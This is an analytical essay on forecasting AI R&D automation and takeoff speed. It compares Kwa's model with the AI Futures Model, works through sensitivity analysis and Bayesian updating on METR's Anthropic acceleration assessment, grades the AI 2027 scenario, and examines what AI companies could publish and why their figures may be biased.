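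The delay matters most in the fastest runs. In the example with the *AI 2027* pace, the first doubling of taste takes six months and the tenth would take about a week, far less time than a large training run. If AI benefited from each discovery immediately, its taste would be 20 times as good after 16 months. Reaching that level would take 21 months if the company introduced a new model every three months, and 24 months if it introduced one every six (own arithmetic). Even these longer times are optimistic, because they assume each new model benefits from discoveries made up to the day of its release.

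Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. He distinguishes it from the doubling time of capability, which can keep shrinking while the generation time stays constant if each new model improves on the last by a larger factor than before. A chart of capability could therefore show rapid acceleration while a company still took six months to produce each model. At that pace, a takeoff that needs four generations would take two years.

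Forecasters can measure the length of these cycles before anyone automates coding. A company knows when it discovered a method, when it started training a model with it and when its researchers began using that model. Outsiders mostly see release dates, which also depend on safety testing and commercial plans. If cycles stayed at six months while AI took over more of the research, a takeoff lasting only a few months would be less likely. Shorter cycles would make such a takeoff possible, but it would still require enough research taste and experiment compute.

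AI can improve an existing model without a full training run, either by improving the software that gives it tools and instructions or by training it a little further. Each round of these improvements may take days or weeks, so forecasters also need to know how much of the improvement between major models comes from them. If most of it does, the interval between large training runs is a poor guide to how short a takeoff could be.

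## How the answers change when the model is built differently

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began forecasting a slower takeoff, partly because it added retraining time to its model. This changed the model's equations rather than a parameter estimate. Forecasters usually report sensitivity to parameters, which is how far a date moves when one parameter varies within its plausible range. Sensitivity to structure is how far the date moves when someone replaces an equation, adds a process or bases the model on different data. A Monte Carlo analysis varies only the parameters, because every run uses the same equations.

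### Measuring sensitivity to parameters

Davidson ranked the parameters in his Full Takeoff Model by varying them one at a time. This method takes little computation and its results are easy to read, but it can miss effects that appear only when two parameters change together.

A toy model might have two yes-or-no settings: whether automation is slow and whether ideas quickly get harder to find. Full automation arrives in 2042 if both are "yes" and in 2032 otherwise. A modeller who starts with both set to "no" and changes only one at a time will find that neither has any effect, even though changing both delays full automation by ten years.

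Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid this by varying all the parameters at once. The first-order index of a parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, such as a date, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average over all runs that share one value of Xᵢ. The index is the share of the variance in the date that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning Xᵢ. A total index also counts the parameter's interactions with others:

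Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for every parameter except Xᵢ. In the toy model, suppose each setting is true in half of the runs. The average date is 2032 if automation is fast and 2037 if it is slow. Those averages have a variance of 6.25, and the date itself has a variance of 18.75, so the first-order index is one third. The other setting also gets one third, and the interaction accounts for the rest. Each total index is two thirds (own arithmetic).

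Both kinds of index depend on which runs the modeller includes. In a simulation model of a project, Graham, Moore and Choi (2002) found that runs constrained to fit past data gave tight confidence intervals for some outcomes, while ordinary Monte Carlo runs gave substantially misleading intervals. A ranking of AI parameters has the same weakness if it includes runs that existing data rule out.

### Influential parameters that leave no early trace

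A parameter can move the final date by years without affecting anything that forecasters can measure now. If effective compute grows 13x a year, the time until AI can do 99% of research tasks in Kwa's model is

t = (ln 99 − ln(f₀/(1−f₀))) × (1/v) / ln 13

where f₀ is the share it can do today and v is the automation velocity. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from an f₀ of 40% and a 1/v of 2.85 (own arithmetic).

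| Assumption | Change in the date of 99% automation | Speedup from AI after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v is 1.5 or 4.2 | 5.3 years | 4.7x or 2.2x |
| AI can do 50% or 25% of tasks today | 1.2 years | 3.5x or 1.8x |
| Effective compute grows 13x or 5x a year after year three | 1.5 years | 2.6x in both |

A slowdown after year three moves the date further than the starting share does, but no test of AI systems in the first three years could reveal it. Forecasters would have to look at chipmakers' building plans instead. A good uplift study might already detect the gap that the starting share produces, but learning the share would remove only about a year of uncertainty from the forecast. Automation velocity has a large effect on the date and can also be detected early.

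A Sobol index measures only how much an assumption affects the forecast date. If the first two assumptions in the table follow symmetric triangular distributions over Kwa's ranges, velocity accounts for about 95% of the variance in that date and the starting share for about 5% (own arithmetic). The parameter that produces the AI Futures Model's range of 2028 to 2049 would also have a high index, even though time horizons with and without acceleration are still almost identical when they reach the ceiling of METR's tasks.

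A parameter can also affect takeoff speed indirectly. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noticed that changing this same parameter from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over 4, although in the model it only sets the compute requirement for the Automated Coder. One of the developers suspected that a late takeoff is slower because compute is growing more slowly by then. He tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to about the same date with a different parameter, the current doubling time of the horizon. Takeoff again lasted 4 years and 2 months. Evidence about either parameter therefore bears on takeoff speed mainly by changing the predicted start of takeoff.

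### What matters in Kwa's model

Kwa's sensitivity analysis is better than a one-at-a-time analysis because, for each value of a parameter, he drew all the others from their full ranges and took the median date of 99% automation. This is similar to a first-order Sobol index, but with a median in place of the mean, so it shows each parameter's typical effect but not its interactions with other parameters.

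In his results, high β and slow automation delay the date most. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of 2034. Slow automation pushes the median into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, the value at which effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

Labour's share of the returns to research matters surprisingly little because, according to Kwa's note for METR, labour and compute are both growing fast. With the middle automation velocity, the human staff's effective labour, counting both hiring and help from AI, grows about 3.2-fold in the first year, and compute grows 2.6-fold. Raising labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 then changes the growth in research effort only from 2.4x to 2.5x. If compute stopped growing, the same change would raise the growth in research effort from 1.13x to 1.44x (own arithmetic). Labour's share is therefore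 unimportant only while compute keeps growing. Kwa's analysis cannot show this because every run uses the same compute series.

### Eight parameters or 33

Kwa built his model in about 15 hours by simplifying the AI Futures Model. Several of his simplifications change how automation turns into research.

**Substitution between tasks.** Kwa assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another, which gives a speedup of 1/(1−f). The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution, with a parameter ρ of −2. If AI labour on automated tasks is unlimited, the speedup in coding labour becomes (1−f)^(−1.5). At 99% automation, this raises the speedup from 100x to 1,000x. The table, calculated for this report, shows the share of tasks that AI must be able to do for each speedup.

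| Speedup | No substitution | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 50% | 37% |
| 4x | 75% | 60% |
| 10x | 90% | 78% |
| 20x | 95% | 86% |

Two models that both give a speedup of 2x can therefore differ by 13 percentage points in the automated share. Measuring both quantities for the same engineers might show which equation is more accurate, though an error of 10 points in the share would almost hide the difference. The AI Futures Model also assumes that AI is at first only somewhat faster than people at newly automated tasks, which reduces the gap. If AI supplied three times the original human labour on half of the tasks, the speedup with ρ at −2 would be about 2.4x instead of 2.8x (own arithmetic).

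**Full automation.** The AI Futures Model's curve for coding has a ceiling of 105%, so it reaches 100% when Kwa's curve, which never does, is at 95%. At the middle velocity, and with effective compute growing 13x a year, Kwa's curve takes another 1.8 years to reach 99%. When Kwa's curve is at 50%, the AI Futures Model's curve is at 52.5% (own arithmetic), and no current measurement could detect that difference.

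**Labour and compute.** Kwa combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough labour can raise research effort without limit even if compute is fixed. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of either input eventually limits progress. Kwa argues that this choice hardly affects his dates, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 3.2 with Kwa's function and 2.9 with the AI Futures Model's. A hundred times the labour gives 10x and 6.7x, and a million times gives 1,000x and 43x (own arithmetic). Kwa's argument therefore holds fairly well up to automation, but the choice becomes very important during takeoff, which he doesn't try to forecast.

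Kwa thinks only one of his changes, the use of Cobb-Douglas, makes automation arrive sooner. The median still falls in 2032, and he concludes that the larger model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful evidence that a forecast of the early 2030s does not depend on using time horizons or treating research taste separately. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took his parameter ranges partly from other timeline models and chose a compute series that approximates the AI Futures Model's after 2030.

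Neither model includes the feedback loop in *GATE*, where AI raises economic output and some of the gain pays for more AI investment. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about how much that loop matters.

Both models also make a less obvious choice: they tie capability to effective compute rather than to calendar time. Another commenter on the December post argued that a straight line over time would have predicted progress in semiconductors better than a line based on investment. Someone replied by citing a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues. Predicting cost from cumulative production worked slightly better than predicting it from time, but the two were nearly equal because production usually grew exponentially. For AI, effective compute and calendar time will give different predictions only when the growth rate of effective compute changes. If that rate fell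 from 13x to 5x a year, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would still do so if capability follows the calendar, but would take 6.4 months to double if it follows effective compute (own arithmetic).

### Replacing the AI 2027 model

The clearest measurement of structural sensitivity comes from the forecasters who replaced their own model. With median parameters, the time-horizon version of the *AI 2027* model dated the superhuman coder to January 2027, or September 2028 if horizons grew exponentially. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, gave December 2031. The post announcing the new model divides the nearly five-year difference from the earlier date as follows:

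| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came from new data, which showed 80% time horizons rising more slowly than the old parameters had predicted. The rest came from the forecasters changing their minds about how to model the world or what to assume about it. If the changes interact, the size of each entry also depends on the order of the changes.

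The largest entry is partly due to a mistake in the old equations, which implied that software improvements never get harder to find. An AI that permanently doubled research speed would therefore permanently double the growth rate of software. In the growth equation that both newer models use, the boost to the growth rate fades as the easier ideas run out. Across Kwa's range for β, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software 2 to 10 times as efficient as it would have been otherwise. At 5x growth a year, that is a one-time gain of 5 to 17 months (own arithmetic), whereas in the old model the same doubling added an extra year's worth of progress every year.

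The old model also overestimated the contribution of AI systems partway to the superhuman coder. Half of the excess came from a bug in how the code filled in values between today's AI and that milestone, and half came from an optimistic choice of method, neither of which a survey of parameter values would have revealed.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that press reports exaggerated the shift by comparing different statistics. Several newspapers compared the year the group had named in 2025 as most likely with the new model's output at median parameters. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so some of the apparent delay was a gap that already existed in the 2025 forecast. The output at median parameters can differ from both, because a model's output does not change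 linearly with its parameters.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed some of the delay about three months after the new model came out, moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

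### The revenue anchor

The forecasters can change the AI Futures Model's answer without touching most of its equations by choosing a different anchor, the measured trend that sets how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The revenue anchor assumes that the leading AI developer's annual revenue is an exponential function of its ECI score:

revenue = R₀ × 10^((ECI − ECI₀)/15)

R₀ and ECI₀ are today's revenue and ECI. The AI Futures Project bases the formula on revenue having grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading developer will have when the Automated Coder arrives, and the formula converts it into a capability level. If ECI rose 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and use a current rate of 5x to 7x a year.

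Revenue is much easier to measure than coding uplift, but capability is only one driver of it. The forecasters also mention the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on it. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI (2026) point out that revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more customers would adopt the existing ones. They add that new capabilities could each start their own wave of adoption, as ChatGPT and coding agents did, or the market as a whole could become saturated.

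The growth rate also depends heavily on whose revenue a forecaster counts. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, or about 14x a year, but part of that growth came from catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. The leading developer's revenue rose about fivefold over the same period, from OpenAI's $13 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion. Starting from $65 billion, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 12 months at Anthropic's growth rate, 20 months at the leading developer's and 30 months at OpenAI's (own arithmetic).

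The change of leader also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its share. A constant difference doesn't affect either company's own growth rate, but it inflates growth measured across the change of leader.

Combining the two companies removes the catching-up effect. Their joint revenue grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5x in the first eight months of 2026. The ECI trend rose about 15 points a year in both 2025 and 2026, so revenue growth per 15 points rose from 4.7x to 7.5x, and other drivers must matter a good deal. Both figures are below the tenfold relationship in the anchor. Growth may already have slowed within 2026, from about 11x a year in the first quarter to about 7x in the following four months (own arithmetic), although You and Bye warn against taking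 short-run comparisons literally.

### Whether three anchors confirm one another

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizon, uplift and revenue. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, and the agreement made him slightly more confident in the forecast. That would be reasonable if the three methods could go wrong independently.

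The forecasts based on the time-horizon, revenue and uplift anchors share most of the model. The part that converts capability into coding uplift has three free settings: today's uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives. The time-horizon and revenue anchors set that capability level directly. The uplift anchor sets how fast uplift is growing, and the model calculates the capability level from that. All three forecasts use the same growth in compute and staff and the same returns to research, so if the model overestimates how fast capability will grow, all three dates will be too early.

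The anchors differ mainly in a threshold that nobody has observed. Kokotajlo's uplift estimates put the Automated Coder about 21 months after August 2026. Revenue growth of 5x to 7x a year gives the same date if the threshold is between $1.1 trillion and $2 trillion. So does a four-month doubling of the 80% time horizon if the threshold is about two months of work (own arithmetic). These thresholds are defensible, but so are very different ones. With revenue growing 6x a year, a threshold of $300 billion gives 10 months and one of $10 trillion gives 34 (own arithmetic). Someone who already expects the Automated Coder around 2028 will tend to choose the threshold by picturing an AI company's revenue in 2028, without doing any calculation.

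The three dates agree suspiciously closely. If each method had an independent error with a standard deviation of two years, which is modest for forecasts of this kind, all three dates would fall within a year of one another only about 7% of the time (own arithmetic). Kokotajlo may have been lucky, or the methods may be more accurate than that, but a simpler explanation is a shared source of error, such as the unconscious bias the group admits is possible.

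Kokotajlo also cites a fourth method, based on the group's estimate that real progress has moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so this mostly compares his earlier view with his current one. The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays constant, even though progress accelerates in the scenario.

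A better test would have a different person choose the parameters for each anchor, without seeing the others' choices or any resulting date. If the dates still agreed, we could trust the thresholds more, although any errors in the parts of the model that the anchors share would remain. Until someone tries this, the agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with one another, which doesn't justify narrowing the forecast much.

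### Superhuman researchers before 2036

After trying many variations of the AI Futures Model, Kwa wrote that "any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036", unless progress is deliberately slowed or hits a wall. By a wall he means roughly that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a breakthrough in model design, and companies run out of new ways to turn spending into performance.

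This is plausible as a claim about medians but too strong as a claim about every reasonable model, because changing one debatable setting in the AI Futures Model can contradict it. If time horizons grow exponentially with effective compute, the model predicts the Automated Coder in 2034 with Kokotajlo's other December 2025 parameters, five years later than before. The website user who made the same change got 2042. Kwa distrusts time horizons and would probably reject those runs, but many forecasters consider an exponential trend the natural default. Kwa's own model can also miss the deadline, because his range for 1/v includes values above 3.6.

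A later date remains plausible even when the median is before 2036. In August 2026, the AI Futures Model with Halstead's parameters gave a nearly 90% probability that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that even full coding automation comes later.

Slower forecasts do not refute Kwa either. The 2047 median in the 2023 survey of AI academics was for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, a much harder milestone than automating AI research. The gap between that date and the survey's other median, 2116, suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Some may also have expected regulation or a technical barrier, both of which Kwa excludes, so part of the disagreement is about how likely those are.

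Kwa and the AI Futures Project both assume that research divides into tasks, which AI takes over smoothly as effective compute grows. A sceptic might reject these assumptions. Lifland says the AI Futures Model also treats progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms. A commenter on the December post said the worry about a temporary surge in reinforcement learning also applied to expert-written training data and longer thinking time, which companies were scaling up from a very low base. Lifland replied that he had allowed for a slowdown by assuming a longer doubling time than the recent trend implied.

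In Kwa's equations, AI that does 40% of tasks in January 2026 reaches 99% by January 2036 at the middle automation velocity if effective compute grows at least 4.2x a year on average. Compute grows about 2.1x a year in his series, so software efficiency has to grow about 2x a year, compared with 5x today. At the slow end of his range for automation, it has to grow about 3.9x a year (own arithmetic). AI could therefore still reach 99% by the deadline after a large slowdown in algorithmic progress if automation is moderately fast, but not if it is slow. Evidence that the last few per cent of research tasks are much harder than the S-shaped curve implies would undermine the claim even if effective compute kept growing at today's rate.

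## Updating the runs on new data

A single measurement will seldom refute a run outright. Usually it makes some runs more credible than others, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The forecaster gives each run a weight, multiplies it by the probability of the measured value if that run were true, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If measurement errors are normally distributed,

new weight of run i ∝ old weight × exp(−(y − mᵢ)² / 2σ²)

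Here y is the measured value, mᵢ is the value run i predicted, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. For a quantity like speedup, whose errors are naturally multiplicative, all three are on a log scale. The new forecast is the average of the same runs with the new weights, so it requires no new simulations.

### Four runs and one measurement

As an example, four runs of Kwa's model start in January 2026 with AI able to do 40% of research tasks, and effective compute grows 13x a year. The runs differ only in how slowly automation proceeds (1/v). If a study in January 2027 finds that AI speeds up research labour 4x, with a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of 1.5, the weights change as follows (own arithmetic).

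| 1/v | AI can do 99% of tasks | Predicted speedup | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | late 2028 | 4.7x | 25% | 37% |
| 2.4 | autumn 2030 | 2.9x | 25% | 30% |
| 3.3 | mid-2032 | 2.5x | 25% | 19% |
| 4.2 | early 2034 | 2.2x | 25% | 14% |

The average date moves about eight months earlier, from mid-2031 to late 2030. The slowest run predicted little more than half the measured speedup and still keeps 14% of the weight, because an error of that size is not rare.

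If the researchers had measured the same value but understated their error, reporting a factor of 1.2, the fastest run would get over 70% of the weight and the slowest less than 1%. The probability of 99% automation before 2031, which was 50% before the study, would rise to 97% instead of 67% (own arithmetic).

Counting the same evidence several times has a similar effect. If four indicators all point to a 4x speedup and the forecaster treats their errors as independent, the combined error is half as large and the probability rises to 94%. But indicators often share errors, for instance because they come from the same company's staff. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, n indicators are worth only

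n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.8, four are worth about 1.2, and the probability is 69%, hardly more than a single indicator would give (own arithmetic).

Good data can also leave a forecaster less certain. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that another year of data should, on average, narrow the project's forecast for the Automated Coder, but that evidence for later dates might widen it. Compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about the required capability covers more time.

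Reweighting cannot show that every run is wrong, because the weights always add up to 1. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, had given the estimated 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic a probability below 4%, so fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs would have reached it. A forecaster in that position should draw many more runs with settings like those of these few runs and check whether the equations leave something out.

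### How large is the error on METR's estimate?

The 1.7-fold figure is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment reports a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to the baseline of 1 gives the 1.7-fold speedup that the forecasters used (own arithmetic).

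The interval leaves out an important source of error, the choice of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Two equally credible runs might predict different speedups, one that progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before and the other 1.9 times. A reading of 1.9x with METR's published interval favours the faster run by about 60 to 1. If the interval were 1.1 to 2.9, the odds would be about 6 to 1. A reading of 1.4x, with the same proportional error as METR's published figure, would favour the slower run by about 4 to 1 (own arithmetic). The choice of analysis therefore affects the odds more than the noise within any one analysis does.

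METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment. Besides analyzing benchmarks, they saw data on compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. This is a reason to trust their central estimate more than the benchmark analysis alone would justify. Outsiders cannot tell how much more, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

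### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can also update a single detailed scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the group's own scenario. It estimates a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast. It then averages the results by category and concludes that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

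| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speedup of AI software research | rising through 2025 | at the end of 2025, about the level originally assumed for the start |
| Compute | rising steadily | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

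The average depends on how the forecasters group the predictions. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. They preferred the category average because most of their uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Averaging by category sensibly avoids counting related indicators as separate evidence.

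They dated the takeoff by stretching the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the start of the takeoff moves from 21 months after publication to 32, and the end from 33 months to 51 (own arithmetic). The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

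The forecasters judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. This deserves less weight because they were grading their own scenario and some predictions were loosely worded. One reader took a prediction that companies would update models "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, and gave it only a B or B-minus. The scenario was clearly wrong about the size of the leading company's advantage, which it put at 3 to 9 months and the forecasters now put at 0 to 2 months.

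In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the forecasters had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. Their largest error by then was about public awareness of AI. One of them conceded that they should perhaps have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make capabilities improve faster.

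After METR's assessment, the forecasters reversed their earlier conclusion about the acceleration due to AI. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they now put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*, if METR was right. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Zvi thinks the change was in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that much of the evidence was available months earlier in what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about themselves.

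### How a revised starting point changes the grade

Speedup from AI had been one of the slowest measures in February, with a pace of only 17%, mainly because of a revision to its starting point. The AI Futures Project later explained that *AI 2027* had assumed too high an uplift for early 2025 because it was published before METR reported that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down. Uplift in late 2025 was only about as high as the original figure for the start of the year.

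The estimated pace of progress can depend heavily on the starting value and the assumed trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose a scenario predicts that the gain from AI will rise from 10% to 30% in a year, and researchers measure 13% at the end. The gain has risen by 3 percentage points instead of 20, which is 15% of the predicted pace. Then a trial shows that the true starting gain was 3%. The gain has therefore risen by 10 points, which is 50% of the predicted pace on a linear trend. On an exponential trend, it is 133% of the predicted pace, because the gain has more than quadrupled and the scenario had it tripling (own arithmetic).

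The real gain is behind the scenario's schedule but is growing faster than the scenario's. If both trends continued, it would overtake the scenario's gain after about 2.3 years (own arithmetic). Estimates of automation velocity depend on the growth rate, so a lower estimate of early uplift can be evidence for faster automation even though it worsens the scenario's grade.

Time horizons raise a similar problem. In February, the 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the *AI 2027* timeline model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error. On a trajectory at *AI 2027* speed, the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 is about three working weeks in the old model and about a year in the AI Futures Model. These predictions differ about 17-fold (own arithmetic), so the same measurement could be far ahead of one and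 far behind the other.

### What an average pace hides

Two different worlds could both get a grade of 65%. In one, compute grows at 100% of the scenario's pace and the automated share of research at 30%. In the other, the figures are reversed. In the first world, automation seems to take much more effective compute than the scenario assumed, so the delay would persist even if companies kept building data centres on schedule. In the second, a given increase in compute produces more automation than expected, and progress could speed up once chip supply recovers.

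Rival models disagree about this relationship, and averaging the two numbers hides it. The February results looked more like the first world, with compute mostly on pace while coding scores and uplift lagged. Revenue, however, was slightly ahead and has since moved further ahead. The scenario projected $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had reportedly passed that by July.

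Keeping the grades separate and using each one to reweight runs would be more informative than averaging them. A run with slow automation would then lose weight when uplift rises quickly, whatever happens to valuations. Forecasters would have to specify an error for every measure and a correlation for every pair. This is harder than averaging, but it forces them to say which indicators they think measure the same thing.

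### Why older data cannot test the main mechanism

Forecasters in other fields often test a model by starting it in the past and comparing its output with what happened. Kwa doubts that this would work for his model because AI did so little AI research before 2025, and the runs support his doubt. If, as before, AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and effective compute had been growing 13x a year, the speedup from AI in January 2024 was 1.02x with the fastest automation in Kwa's range and 1.20x with the slowest. With returns to labour of 0.2, research effort differed by only about 3% between the two (own arithmetic). Estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to show that difference.

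Data from before 2025 could still test the rest of the growth equation, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. A good result would show that the model describes research done by people, but it would provide very little evidence about automation velocity. The test would also be partly circular, because the developers of the timeline models behind Kwa's parameter ranges already knew how AI had progressed.

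The year 2025 is more useful because the same two runs already differ noticeably at its start (1.12x and 1.36x). METR's early-2025 trial found a slowdown, which favours the faster run. This evidence is weak because the developers were working on open-source software and Kwa's formula cannot produce a slowdown. For later years, in its note, METR suggests recording how many things companies automate each year and using AI judges to rate the difficulty and success of tasks in transcripts of real agent use. Companies could apply both methods to records they already hold.

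### What companies could publish

Anyone can follow model releases, benchmark scores and, roughly, revenue. Evaluators such as METR sometimes see unreleased models' results and internal surveys, on terms the company agrees to. Only the companies can routinely see how they divide their compute or how much of a research project AI did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drew up a list of data that companies could measure and feasibly share. The table gives the main items.

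| Data to publish | What it would help estimate | Public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth of research effort | Total headcount, growing 2x to 3x a year |
| Experiment compute by field and year | Growth of research effort, and how far compute limits it | An estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 |
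| Compute for running AI in research | Growth of research effort, and its response to capability | A 100-fold rise in the share OpenAI uses for internal coding, without the share itself |
| Total R&D spending and an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, by a separate route | Compute spending at several companies, but not over time |
| Trials giving teams different amounts of labour and compute | How well labour can replace compute | Inconclusive estimates from past spending |
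| Trials of staff using more and less capable models | Response of research effort to capability | Staff surveys and code volume |
| Results of AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Response of research effort to capability | Benchmark scores in system cards |
| Software gains at several sizes of training run | Response of capability to software efficiency | Estimates suggesting that gains depend on scale |
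| Spending on data, and revenue and financing costs | Feedback through investment | Revenue, at infrequent intervals |

Some of these items would take almost no effort to publish. OpenAI's 100-fold rise could mean that internal coding's share of research compute went from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. Publishing the current share would show which is right and help show how strongly research effort responds to better AI.

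Randomised trials of labour and compute would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling is probably too small a change to ask about. In the earlier comparison of two elasticities, doubling labour produced a gap of only 9% in research effort, which few managers could reliably detect. A tenfold increase would produce a 2.4-fold gap, but managers have less experience of changes that large.

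Companies have released more information in 2026 than before. METR cites Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the system cards for Mythos and GPT-5.6 as examples. *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

In November, OpenAI also published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Larger training runs and better software both reduce it, so the trend is evidence about effective compute. Outsiders would also need each model's training compute to isolate software efficiency.

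### Incentives behind the figures

A company has reasons to make AI's contribution to its research look large. If it sells coding agents, evidence that they work well inside the company helps to sell them. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares when it invited METR in, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and investors pay more for companies they expect to grow.

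Safety commitments create the opposite incentive, because a high figure can oblige a company to do more. This makes the company a poor judge of whether it has crossed a threshold that is open to interpretation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

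A company can act on either incentive without lying, by choosing which true figures to publish. The most informative figures are often the most sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially valuable and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but acting on it leaves the published evidence unrepresentative of what the company knows. METR's terms reduced this problem by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

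Employees' estimates are a separate source of bias. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. If that were a serial speedup, AI progress would be about 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, well above the 1.7 times the forecasters used. The figures would agree if software progress depended less on labour, with an exponent of about 0.3 instead of 0.55 (own arithmetic). Staff may be exaggerating, or experiments may be slowing them down, and the two numbers alone cannot show which.

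Forecasters can allow for this by giving each company's figures a shared, unknown bias when they reweight runs, so that they don't treat a staff survey and a count of AI-written code from the same company as independent confirmation. They should also let the bias change when a figure is put to a new use. For example, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. If regulators or rival companies adopted it as a limit, a developer could keep its pretraining perplexity within the limit while its models kept improving through reinforcement learning. A perplexity trend that had tracked capability fairly well would then begin to understate it.
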